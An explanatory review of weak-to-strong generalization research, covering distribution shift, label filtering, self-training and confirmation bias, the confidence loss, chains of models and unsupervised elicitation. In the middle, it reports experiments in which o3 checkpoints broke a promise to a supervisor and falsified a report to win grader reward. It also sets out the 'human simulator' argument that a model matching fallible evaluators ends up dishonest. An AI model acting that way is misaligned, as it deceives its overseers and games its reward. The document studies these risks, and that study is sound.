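A teacher can also make more systematic mistakes when it labels data unlike its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs and had it label the same kind of photographs with 19 types of corruption. For 11 of those types, the student was less accurate than its teacher.

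They repeated the comparison on images from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, hospitals and time periods, with the same two networks:

| Data | Teacher | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, without a shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |

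PGR averaged 1.8% on the three shifted datasets, compared with about 61% on ImageNet. The high ceilings rule out a poor student representation as the main cause. The tissue slides are especially informative because each has only two possible labels. If the teacher's errors had been random, about two thirds of the labels would have been correct in any large group of similar slides, and a student with enough labels should have come much closer to 98%. The teacher's errors probably followed a pattern that the student learned, but only a control with randomly flipped labels could confirm this.

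The effect was weaker on text. Jeon and colleagues trained one set of teachers on product reviews and had them label reviews by other people. PGR fell from 31% to 11% for a pair of Llama models and from 53% to 30% for a pair of Qwen models. These figures may understate how much the shift lowered PGR, since the students had more training examples in the shifted condition.

Jeon and colleagues also propose a method that trains several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. With three teachers, it raised average PGR on the shifted image datasets to 16%, which still left most of the gap. Teachers that differ only in their random starting points vary more in accuracy on unfamiliar data, and the method usually gave the most weight to the best one.

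*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines a related problem, in which the relationship between the inputs and the weak labels changes. Models trained on biological data from one cell type still worked moderately well on another, with correlations of about 0.4, but failed on measurements from a later time. XGBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, did better than simpler models on the original kind of data, but at the later time its correlation was only 0.056 and its squared error was larger than that of always predicting the average. Greater flexibility didn't protect against a change in the supervision here, though the result may not carry over to language models because the models tested had no pretraining.

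A more direct solution is to remove the wrong labels before the student can learn from them. In one experiment from *Trust Functions*, a teacher with 1 billion parameters labelled multiple-choice questions for a student with 13 billion:

| Student's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Weak labels that the filter rated most reliable | 80.9% |
| Clean labels | 81.2% |

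The student trained on the same number of examples each time, so the extra accuracy came from choosing better ones. Some of the gain may come from easier questions, which the filter also favours. The filter also has to learn from correct labels on a related task, and it became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It can therefore remove many learnable errors, but only if correct labels exist for a similar enough task.

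### Predicting what the supervisor would say

Learnable errors are a particular concern when people supervise a model that knows more than they do. The model could learn to report its best judgement or to predict what its supervisors would say. Christiano and colleagues call the second possibility the *human simulator*. They raised it in their work on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

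A model that always gives the correct answer and a model that perfectly simulates its supervisors behave identically wherever the supervisors are right. Suppose people label 10,000 examples and get 500 wrong. The correct model disagrees with 500 labels and the simulator disagrees with none, so training favours the simulator. If people correct all 500 labels, the two models fit the labels equally well. Better labels can therefore remove the pressure towards simulation, but they don't ensure that the model is honest.

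*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, an agent that maximises its reward for matching the evaluator's answers is dishonest. The agent earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the agent is 95% sure that the true answer is "yes" but 80% sure that the evaluator will say "no". Answering "no" earns 0.8 on average, while answering "yes" earns 0.2. This conflict can't arise if the evaluator is always right or if its mistakes are rare and unpredictable.

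The theorem describes the agent with the highest reward, which ordinary training may not find. A student whose training stops early, or that can't represent its supervisor's mistakes, may still answer correctly. How much the human-simulator argument applies in practice therefore depends on the same conditions that allow a student to outperform its teacher.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs and training reinforces those that a grader scores highly. Some evidence suggests that this can make the model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They finetuned two copies of each version on invented articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards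 finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

The models then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. Breaking the promise allowed them to finish the task. They broke it this often:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
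|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar increase on a task that pressured the model to falsify a report. They also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two.

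This differs from weak-to-strong training, where the student learns from a fixed set of labels chosen before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores whatever the model produces, so the model can stumble on outputs that the grader wrongly rewards and then produce more of them. The graders in such runs are also often automated tests rather than weaker models. The experiment supports the idea that a model can come to distinguish what its grader rewards from what its developers want and act on the former, but it doesn't show that imitating a fixed set of flawed labels has this effect.

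A common reply to the human-simulator argument is that today's models are often bad at imitating weaker ones. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, and they cite earlier studies in which models struggled to match another model's predictions despite having enough capacity to do so. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found a similar weakness when language models simulated real students talking to a tutor. Even the best methods reproduced the students' behaviour poorly. But real students are partly unpredictable, so no method could score perfectly, and it is unclear how much better one could do.

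Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this weakness. Their students may have had few features useful for predicting a small language model's mistakes. Future models will probably have much better representations of how people think and behave, which would make human mistakes easier to imitate. In the tutoring study, finetuning also produced more realistic imitations than prompting did, and weak-to-strong training finetunes the student on its supervisor's answers.

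## Confirmation bias: when a student trains on its own guesses

A student that ignores its teacher's mistakes can still make its own and then train on them, which is called *confirmation bias*. The student may reject a correct label or guess wrongly on an unlabelled example, and further training then reinforces the wrong answer.

Giving more weight to the student's guesses during training reduces the harm from copying the teacher's mistakes, but it can worsen confirmation bias by making the student's own mistakes harder to undo.

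### A network as its own teacher

Semi-supervised methods often use one network in both roles. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, point out that the network's targets for unlabelled examples may then be wrong, and that if these targets have too much weight, the network can't learn anything new. Their remedy is to build a better teacher from the same network. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta$:

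$$\theta'_t=0.999\,\theta'_{t-1}+0.001\,\theta_t.$$

The teacher is an average of the student over roughly the last thousand training steps, so a mistake the student makes only briefly has little effect on the targets. On photographs of house numbers, a network trained on only 250 labelled images had an error rate of 27.8%. Adding unlabelled images, with the network supplying its own targets, reduced this to 9.7%, and using the averaged teacher's targets instead reduced it to 4.4%. When all 73,257 images had labels, the averaged teacher made no difference.

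In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured the problem more directly. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using correct labels for a few images and the network's own predictions for the rest. After each pass through the data, they replaced the predicted labels with new predictions. The network's confidence in its wrong predictions increased greatly during training.

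They tried two remedies. *Mixup* trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, which makes its predictions less extreme. The other remedy puts at least 16 correctly labelled images in every batch of 100. With 500 correct labels, an average batch would otherwise contain only one. The error rates were:

| Training | 500 correct labels | 4,000 correct labels |
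|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 correct labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Without self-training, the same type of network had an error rate of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. These figures come from a different set of test images and from training with more data augmentation, so the comparison is rough. Still, plain self-training seems to have helped with 4,000 labels and hurt with 500.

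*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) similarly found that better pseudolabels helped more when they were supplied early in training. It also found that confirmation bias was worse with fewer labels.

A weak-to-strong student has no correct labels to add to each batch. Its only outside correction comes from the weak labels, which may contain the same mistakes as its own guesses.

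### How self-training can improve a classifier

*Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) analyses how a classifier can learn from its own labels in a simple case. The data come from two equally common classes, which are spherical Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$ centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 1. A classifier is a unit vector $\beta$ that labels each example $x$ by the sign of $\beta\cdot x$. The best choice of $\beta$ is $\mu$.

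In each round, the current classifier labels the unlabelled examples. The new classifier is the average of all the examples, after reversing the sign of those labelled negative. With unlimited data, this average is

$$(1-2\nu)\,\mu+\sigma\Lambda\,\beta,$$

where $\nu$ is the current error rate and $\Lambda=\sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-(\beta\cdot\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$. The random scatter of the examples cancels out in every direction except $\beta$, which determined the labels. What remains is a mixture of the right direction and the old one, so the classifier turns towards $\mu$ whenever its error rate is below one half.

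For example, let $\sigma=0.75$ and let the first classifier point 60 degrees away from $\mu$. Its error rate is 25.2%. One round reduces this to 12.3% and a second to 9.4%, close to the best possible 9.1%. If the first classifier is wrong more often than right, $1-2\nu$ is negative, and the same process leads to a classifier that swaps the two classes.

With limited data, the scatter no longer cancels completely, and the classifier can get stuck before reaching the best direction. In simulations with 400 dimensions and 20 labelled examples, three rounds on fresh unlabelled examples did noticeably better than 20 rounds that reused the same unlabelled examples. Oymak and Gulcu attribute the difference to confirmation bias. Discarding the least confident examples also helped.

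*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger result for a wider family of symmetric clouds and for ordinary gradient training. If the first classifier's error is below a fixed constant, self-training gets within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best possible error, using roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled examples in $d$ dimensions. The first classifier can come from any source, including a weak teacher.

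But the constant is very small. For bell-shaped clouds, the theorem gives at most about 0.0016, so the first classifier must be right on more than 99.8% of examples. Such proofs often have loose constants, and the example above converges from an error rate of 25%. The theorem shows that a good enough start is sufficient, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular teacher is good enough.

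### Cases in which the error stays

Self-training can also leave a classifier unchanged. Suppose the two classes meet without a gap, so the data form a single bell-shaped cloud, longest along $\mu$. Oymak and Gulcu prove that a student fitted to the current labels by least squares learns the same direction $\beta$, even with unlimited data. Least squares corrects for the cloud's greater spread along $\mu$, which exactly cancels the pull towards $\mu$.

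Stopping after one gradient step avoids the cancellation. The new direction is then proportional to

$$\sigma^2\beta+(\beta\cdot\mu)\,\mu,$$

which turns a classifier that is 60 degrees off to about 32 degrees when $\sigma=0.75$. A ridge penalty also helps. As with the early-stopping theory, these methods work because the data vary most along the direction that matters for the task.

In another of their examples, one class lies to the left of a gap and the other to the right, but a wider gap separates the top of the data from the bottom. Self-training without correct labels tends to place the boundary in the wider gap. The resulting classifier is confident and its boundary runs through an empty region, but it separates top from bottom rather than the two classes.

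### Dropping or keeping a misleading feature

A teacher may rely on a misleading feature, such as the length of a question. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, prove that self-training can remove this reliance, under three main conditions:

- In the unlabelled data, the misleading feature is unrelated to the correct label and to the useful features.
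- The useful features form well-separated clusters that are neither too wide nor too narrow.
- The first classifier is reasonably accurate on these data and doesn't rely too heavily on the misleading feature.

Let $t$ be the classifier's score, whose sign gives the label. Training the classifier on its own labels reduces the loss $e^{-|t|}$, which is large for scores near zero. Suppose the misleading feature randomly adds 1 to the score or subtracts 1. This raises the average loss from 0.050 to 0.077 for an example with a score of 3, so training reduces the feature's weight. But for an example with a score of 0, it lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37, so training increases the weight.

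The outcome depends on which examples have more influence. Suppose 99% of examples are correct with a score of 10, and the other 1% have a score of 0. The confident examples have almost no loss left to reduce. Adding the misleading feature lowers the average loss from 0.0100 to 0.0037, so the classifier comes to rely on it more, even though it is right on at least 99% of the data. Chen and colleagues use a similar example to explain why their theorem needs examples at intermediate levels of confidence.

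In weak-to-strong training, the condition on the unlabelled data may be the hardest to meet. If long questions are usually false in the student's data as well as the teacher's, nothing in the data corrects the student's use of length. The expansion guarantee by Wei and colleagues doesn't require bell-shaped features, but it also needs a reasonably accurate teacher.

### The confidence loss step by step

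The confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues used on their language tasks, combines weak labels with self-training. For each example, let $w$ be the teacher's probability that the answer is "yes", and let $\hat s$ be the student's own current guess, rounded to 1 or 0. The student trains towards

$$\text{target}=(1-a)\,w+a\,\hat s.$$

The weight $a$ starts at 0, so training begins with the weak labels alone. It then rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

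If the student's guess is "yes", the target is $a+(1-a)w$:

| Weight on the student's guess, $a$ | Teacher certain of "no" ($w=0$) | Teacher fairly sure of "no" ($w=0.2$) | Teacher certain of "yes" ($w=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 |

At $a=0.75$, whatever the teacher's label, the target is at least 0.75 if the student's guess is "yes" and at most 0.25 if it is "no". A weak label can still make the student less certain, but it can't by itself reverse the student's answer. At $a=0.5$, a teacher that is certain of the opposite answer produces a target of 0.5. This leaves the student undecided, so what it learns from other examples can determine its answer.

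For the largest students, $a$ passed 0.5 two thirds of the way through the warm-up, or about 13% of the way through training. These students trained for two epochs, so they had seen only about 27% of the examples by then. Their pretraining and what they had learned from those weak labels determined which guesses the loss then reinforced.

Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch counted as "yes", rather than fixing it at 0.5. If a student favours "yes" on 20 of the 32 examples in a batch, the four weakest of these count as "no". This prevents the student from drifting towards giving every example the same answer, but it also causes some errors. Even when the classes are balanced overall, a random batch of 32 differs from an even split by about two examples on average, so even a perfect student would have about two guesses per batch rounded the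 wrong way. These errors change from batch to batch, so they should largely average out. Burns and colleagues found that balancing batches this way made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few.

### When it should help

Suppose the student's guesses stay fixed after the warm-up. Let $D$ be the share of examples on which the student and teacher then disagree, and $q$ the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. If there are two possible answers, the student's gain over the teacher is $D\,(2q-1)$, by the arithmetic in the first section.

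For a teacher with 70% accuracy and $D=0.2$, the student reaches 82% if it is right in 80% of the disagreements, but falls to 66% if it is right in only 40% of them. Mistakes that the student and teacher share at the end of the warm-up also remain, because both parts of the target reinforce the same wrong answer.

Locking in the student's guesses early is better than plain training if the student would otherwise have learned mostly the teacher's mistakes from then on, but worse if it was still learning the task. The training curves in the section on early stopping suggest that the first case is common when the gap between teacher and student is large, and the second when it is small.

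The results broadly fit this prediction. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. The loss also reduced agreement with the teacher mainly on examples the teacher got wrong. When Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's answer into the question, the loss failed on most tasks, presumably because the student had already learned to use that answer by the end of the warm-up.

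Fixing the guesses early can't explain the whole gain, though. For large gaps, stopping plain training at the best possible point added about 15 points of PGR, compared with the 55 from the confidence loss. These are medians from different comparisons, so the difference between them is approximate, but it is large. The student's guesses probably kept improving after the warm-up, as they do in the self-training example with two clouds.

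Another of their trials supports this explanation. The *product* loss sets the target by multiplying the teacher's and student's probabilities for each answer and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the target is 0.96. The target stays close to a confident student's guess but moves slightly towards the teacher's, so it never reinforces the student's disagreement with the teacher. In preliminary experiments on two language tasks, the product loss beat plain training but did much worse than the confidence loss. Reinforcing the student's guesses therefore seems to have helped in itself, despite the risk of confirmation bias.

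### Chains of models

A developer can also use several models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next. Burns and colleagues call this *bootstrapping*. It is a form of self-training in which each round trains a larger model.

The most thorough test of training through a chain of models used chess puzzles, with two intermediate models between the original teacher and the final student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles. The performance gap recovered (PGR) improved, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off when students trained directly on the original teacher's labels. In preliminary experiments, chains brought only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

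Burns and colleagues suggest that chains help in chess because PGR there is high for small gaps and low for large ones, so several small steps are better than one big step. On the other tasks, PGR stayed about the same or rose as the gap widened.

However, simple arithmetic predicts a gain even when PGR is the same for every gap. Let each student recover a share $r$ of the difference between its teacher's accuracy and its own ceiling, and let the ceilings rise in equal steps. After three steps, the chain has recovered

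$$\frac{6r-4r^2+r^3}{3}$$

of the original gap. At $r=0.1$, roughly the PGR on reward modelling, this is 19%, nearly twice the result of a single step. Burns and colleagues saw no such improvement. One likely reason is that a student trained on weak labels makes a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests.

Errors could accumulate in the following way. Let each student correct a share $h$ of the wrong labels it receives and give a wrong answer on a share $n$ of the correctly labelled examples. An error rate of $e$ then becomes

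$$e'=(1-h)\,e+n\,(1-e).$$

With $e=0.30$, $h=0.4$ and $n=0.05$, the error rate falls to 21.5%, 16.8% and 14.3% over three steps. But the mistakes that survive the first step are those the first student learned, and a larger model with similar pretraining may learn them just as easily. If $h$ drops to 0.1 after the first step, the error rate rises from 21.5% to 23.3% and then 24.8%, so stopping after one student would be better. In the extreme case of the misfit theory, where every student can represent the same functions, the first student removes all the error that any of them can remove.

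### Students without a teacher

If reinforcing the student's own guesses helps so much, the teacher may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called *internal coherence maximisation*. A pretrained model searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others. The score of a set of labels is

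$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labelled examples})-\text{number of contradictions},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. A contradiction might be marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, the model picks an example, gives it the label that best fits the current set, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally if the score falls, which helps it escape from a bad set of labels. It can also relabel earlier examples.

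Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels:

| Task | The model's own labels | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Judging whether claims are true | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

On a fourth task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, the model's own labels gave 68.0% and labels from individual human annotators gave 65.5%, so the model did better without a weak teacher. Human labels also produced a worse result than the model's own on the blog task, where people were right only about 60% of the time.

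On the true-or-false claims, the method did moderately worse than correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model, but about as well with a 70-billion-parameter model. The confidence loss also worked better with larger students.

Confirmation bias was less of a problem than the two-cloud example might suggest. When every starting label was wrong, accuracy on the claims fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the repeated relabelling, which can gradually correct a few bad labels. Starting with random labels for the *whole* dataset did more harm and often trapped the search.

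A further control seems to contradict the earlier finding that random errors are the least harmful. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's own. The model did worse when prompted with these labels than with its own. A prompt holds a limited number of examples, so random errors have less chance to average out. The model's own errors may also do little harm, because it would probably have made many of them anyway.

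### Settling on the wrong concept

Labels can be easy to predict from one another without being correct, as when every example has the same label. The search almost always ended with such labels on the task of choosing between answers, unless Wen and colleagues enforced the rule that answers A and B can't each be better than the other. This collapse was rare on the true-or-false claims. The balanced threshold in the confidence loss guards against the same failure.

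A less obvious failure occurs when labels follow a sensible concept other than the intended one. Wen and colleagues cite Farquhar and colleagues (2023), who argue that many prominent features of a text can satisfy simple consistency rules, so a method based on such rules may find one of those features instead of the truth. Wen and colleagues hope that requiring labels to predict one another reduces this problem. To show that this requirement can't eliminate the problem, they created pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to choose the better poem, and its labels were no more accurate than chance.

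No method could have succeeded on the poems without some information about the preference. Even a poor teacher could have provided that information if its labels favoured poems about the sun often enough.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the choice of concept more generally. It treats the pretrained model as a *prior*, which rates how plausible each set of answers is before any labels are given, and shows how coherence maximisation and several related methods favour the answers that are jointly most plausible. It also argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice. Coherence is therefore a good guide when the model rates the intended answers as plausible, which it doesn't for a concept like the preference for the sun.

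A short calculation shows what weak labels can add. Suppose the model considers an unintended concept a million times more plausible than the intended one, a preference of about 20 bits. Only examples on which the two concepts give different answers can help to decide between them. If the teacher's labels match the intended concept on 70% of these examples, and the student allows for that error rate, each label supplies on average

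$$(0.7-0.3)\,\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx0.49\text{ bits}$$

in favour of the intended concept. About 41 such labels are enough to overcome the model's preference. If the teacher's labels match the unintended concept on most of these examples, more labels only strengthen the wrong choice.

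## How the outcome changes as the gap between teacher and student widens

A stronger student usually starts closer to the right answers, so it should need less help from its teacher and be more likely to correct the teacher's mistakes. But it also has more capacity to learn those mistakes, and both effects can grow as students improve.

The gap can also widen because the teacher gets weaker, which makes the labels worse but leaves the student unchanged. Studies that compare only the difference in size between the two models don't separate the effect of a weaker teacher from that of a stronger student, although the two effects can be opposite.

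### Both effects in one example

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* illustrates the first effect with a small example. The correct answer is a number $y$ with variance 1. The teacher receives $y$ mixed with noise, and $\eta$ is the share of the mixture's variance that comes from $y$. The teacher's squared error is then $1-\eta$. The student's representation contains $y$ and many minor features that let the student fit the weak labels almost exactly on its training examples. The student's squared error on new examples is $(1-\eta)^2$. If $\eta=0.8$, the teacher's error is 0.2 and the student's is 0.04.

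The student does better because it can't see the teacher's noise, so on new examples it predicts roughly $\eta y$. To add the second effect, suppose that a more capable student can also represent a share $\kappa$ of that noise. With unlimited weak labels, it learns this share too, and its error becomes

$$(1-\eta)^2+\kappa\,\eta(1-\eta).$$

With clean labels, the student would have no error, so measured in squared error,

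$$\text{PGR}=\eta\,(1-\kappa).$$

For $\eta=0.8$, the PGR is 0.8 if the student can represent none of the noise, 0.4 if it can represent half, and 0 if it can represent all of it. The PGR rises as the teacher improves but falls as the student gets better at representing the teacher, even if the student is no worse at the task.

The theories in the earlier sections differ on what happens when the student, the teacher or the number of labels changes:

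| Theory | Stronger student | More accurate teacher | More weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster assumption | Helps if its groups mix fewer classes; hurts if the teacher's mistakes form groups of their own | Helps if the teacher becomes right on most of a group where it was mostly wrong | Make each group's majority more certain, whether right or wrong |
| Expansion | Helps if it answers neighbours more consistently | Lets the student be less consistent | Not part of the theorem |
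| Co-training | Hurts if it sees everything the teacher sees | Reduces the number of labels needed | Help if errors are independent |
| Misfit | Helps while it represents the truth better; hurts once it mainly represents more of the errors | Helps if it removes errors the student can represent | Bring the student closer to its best fit, errors included |
| Early stopping | Helps if it learns the task sooner than the errors | Lowers the smallest error the student can reach | Do no harm if training still stops in time |
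| Scarce labels as a limit | Can help if features are scarcer than labels | Leaves less noise to filter out | Help up to a point, then hurt |

The last row comes from *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher's probabilities matter as well as its accuracy. The paper's bounds on a classifier's error depend on the teacher's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

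In the limiting case, the student has unlimited weak labels, has access to everything in the teacher's input, can represent any function and fits the labels as well as possible. The teacher's function is then the best fit, so the student copies it and the PGR is 0. None of the theories guarantees a gain at this limit, but they disagree about how a student approaches it.

### Three tasks, three patterns

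Burns and colleagues used models that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students outperformed their teachers in almost every pairing, but the effect of a wider gap depended on the task.

On the 22 language datasets, median PGR rose as the student got larger and fell as the teacher got smaller. It was above 20% even when a very weak teacher supervised a student with many orders of magnitude more compute, and it was often above 50% for the largest students.

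In chess, PGR also rose with teacher size but fell with student size. It was above 40% for some small gaps and close to zero for the smallest teachers, whose students solved about the same share of puzzles regardless of student size.

Part of the fall in PGR on chess puzzles could come from a rising ceiling. Suppose the teacher solves 20% of puzzles. If using a larger student raises the student's accuracy from 30% to 35% and the ceiling from 40% to 60%, PGR falls from 0.5 to 0.375 even though the student has improved. But a rising ceiling can't explain why some accuracy curves flattened, and may have turned down, for the largest students.

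On ChatGPT's reward-modelling data, where PGR was usually about 10%, it almost never exceeded 20% even for fairly small gaps.

Burns and colleagues leave open why the language tasks went so much better than reward modelling. The training procedures also differed between tasks:

| | Language tasks | Chess | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak label | Probability of each class | The teacher's single most likely move | Probability that one answer is better |
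| Passes through the data | Up to 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | Yes, by weak labels | No | No |

The chess students made more passes over their labels than the students on language tasks did, and their labels didn't show the teacher's uncertainty. Both differences could encourage students to copy the teacher, so the type of task may not fully explain the contrast in results. But the reward-modelling students made a single pass over softer labels and still recovered little of the performance gap.

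### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers less on all three tasks. On language tasks, the decline was especially steep for questions that the teacher got wrong. They saw the same trend when they measured cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers. If larger students were using their extra capacity to imitate the teacher, agreement should have increased.

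They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. The earlier studies they cite, by Stanton and colleagues (2021) and Furlanello and colleagues (2018), concern *distillation*, which is training one model on another's predictions. Difficulty with imitation helps explain why agreement stays below 100%, but not why the teacher should be harder for larger students to match than for smaller ones.

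Better representations could explain the trend. If a larger model already represents the task well, a few labels are enough to point it to the right answers, while the teacher's particular mistakes remain hard to describe in that representation. Early stopping may also have contributed on the language tasks, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the chess and reward-modelling runs showed the same trend without it.

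Another explanation is that small students would make many of the teacher's mistakes anyway. A student only slightly larger than its teacher, with similar pretraining, will get many of the same questions wrong even if it trains on clean labels. When a question has only two possible answers, the student's wrong answer will match the teacher's even if the student didn't learn it from the teacher.

Comparing each student with its own ceiling model would separate the two. In this invented example, all figures refer to two-way questions that the teacher got wrong:

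| | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after training on clean labels | 70% | 20% |
| Wrong after training on weak labels | 80% | 50% |
| Extra mistakes from weak labels | 10 points | 30 points |

The large student agrees with fewer of the teacher's mistakes than the small student does, but it learned three times as many mistakes from the weak labels. Agreement can therefore fall even as copying increases, because some of the agreement comes from mistakes the student would have made anyway.

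In chess, lower agreement with the teacher didn't bring a higher PGR. A puzzle has many possible moves, so a student can reject the teacher's wrong move and choose another wrong one. The poor results for large chess students can't simply come from more faithful imitation, since they imitated the teacher less.

### Better representations at a fixed size

Comparing models of different sizes can't separate the effects of better representations from those of greater capacity. Yao and colleagues came closer in their checkpoint study by following models of fixed size through pretraining. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with 1-billion-parameter models from the same families as teachers. They froze each checkpoint and trained only a linear layer on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, so the number of trainable weights stayed the same while the representation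 changed.

The failures at roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints are unsurprising, because a large model that has barely begun pretraining isn't yet a strong student. With further pretraining, accuracy levelled off and fluctuated, which fits the prediction that the teacher's errors eventually limit the student.

The accuracy of a linear probe trained with clean labels on a checkpoint's representations predicted weak-to-strong performance better than the checkpoint's pretraining loss did. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong performance. Some of this relationship is to be expected, because a representation that makes a task easy to learn from clean labels will often make it easier to learn from weak ones.

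*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports results that seem to conflict. With its training method, a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model improved more when it learned from another 7B model than when it learned from a 1.5B model, so a smaller gap was better. But gains were larger when a 7B model learned from a 3B model than when a 3B model learned from a 1.5B model, and the paper concludes that stronger students benefit more.

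The first comparison changes only the teacher, and a better teacher should help. The second changes both models, so the better teacher could again be responsible. Training a 3B student and a 7B student with the same 1.5B teacher would isolate the effect of the student.

### What the student could do without a teacher

PGR compares the student with its teacher rather than with what the student could already do, so it can be positive even when training on weak labels makes the student worse. Suppose a teacher is right on 60% of questions and the ceiling is 80%. If a large model reaches 75% from a prompt alone and drops to 72% after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.6.

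Burns and colleagues saw this kind of harm in chess. Their models' pretraining data included many chess games, all by fairly strong players, so the models could solve some puzzles without finetuning, and larger models solved more. In some cases, large students trained by much weaker teachers did worse than the same models without finetuning. A positive PGR therefore doesn't show that the student learned anything from its teacher.

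On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also tried prompting. The prompt described the task, for example by asking for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 otherwise. In some runs they added five labelled examples. Most models did poorly, but on many tasks, prompting the largest ones with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as full finetuning on clean labels.

When prompted with a description of the task and five examples carrying the teacher's labels, the largest students matched or outperformed plain finetuning on the whole weakly labelled training set, though finetuning with the confidence loss generally remained better. If a teacher is right 70% of the time, all five labels are correct in only about 17% of prompts.

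Weak labels still gave worse results than correct ones. Burns and colleagues warn that the models may have seen many of these tasks, or similar ones, during pretraining. They suspect that this helps prompting more than finetuning. If so, prompting would compare less favorably with finetuning on unfamiliar tasks.

The gain from training on weak labels, measured against the untrained student, varies widely. Goel and colleagues found an average gain of about 7 points, but the randomly chosen labels in *Trust Functions* produced a gain of only about 1 point. Even these gains can come partly from learning simpler things, such as the format of the answers.

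Distillation during pretraining has a similar baseline problem, but the baseline is ordinary training on real text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a student with 198 million parameters did better with any of the paper's teachers than with ordinary training. A stronger student, with 1.82 billion parameters, needed a better teacher and did better only with teachers from the largest of four compute budgets.

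### Results on open models

Experiments on open models confirm that students often outperform their teachers, but they cover much smaller gaps than the 2023 study:

| Study | Teacher and student | Task | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B, Llama 3 8B | 21 language datasets | Positive on all |
| Goel and colleagues | 12 pairs, 1–3B and 7–9B | 15 language tasks | 0.46 on average |
| Jeon and colleagues | One Llama pair, one Qwen pair | Product reviews, familiar reviewers | 0.31 and 0.53 |
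| Wen and colleagues | Qwen1.5 0.5B, Qwen3 4B | Chat preferences | 0.23 with the best human-tuned method |

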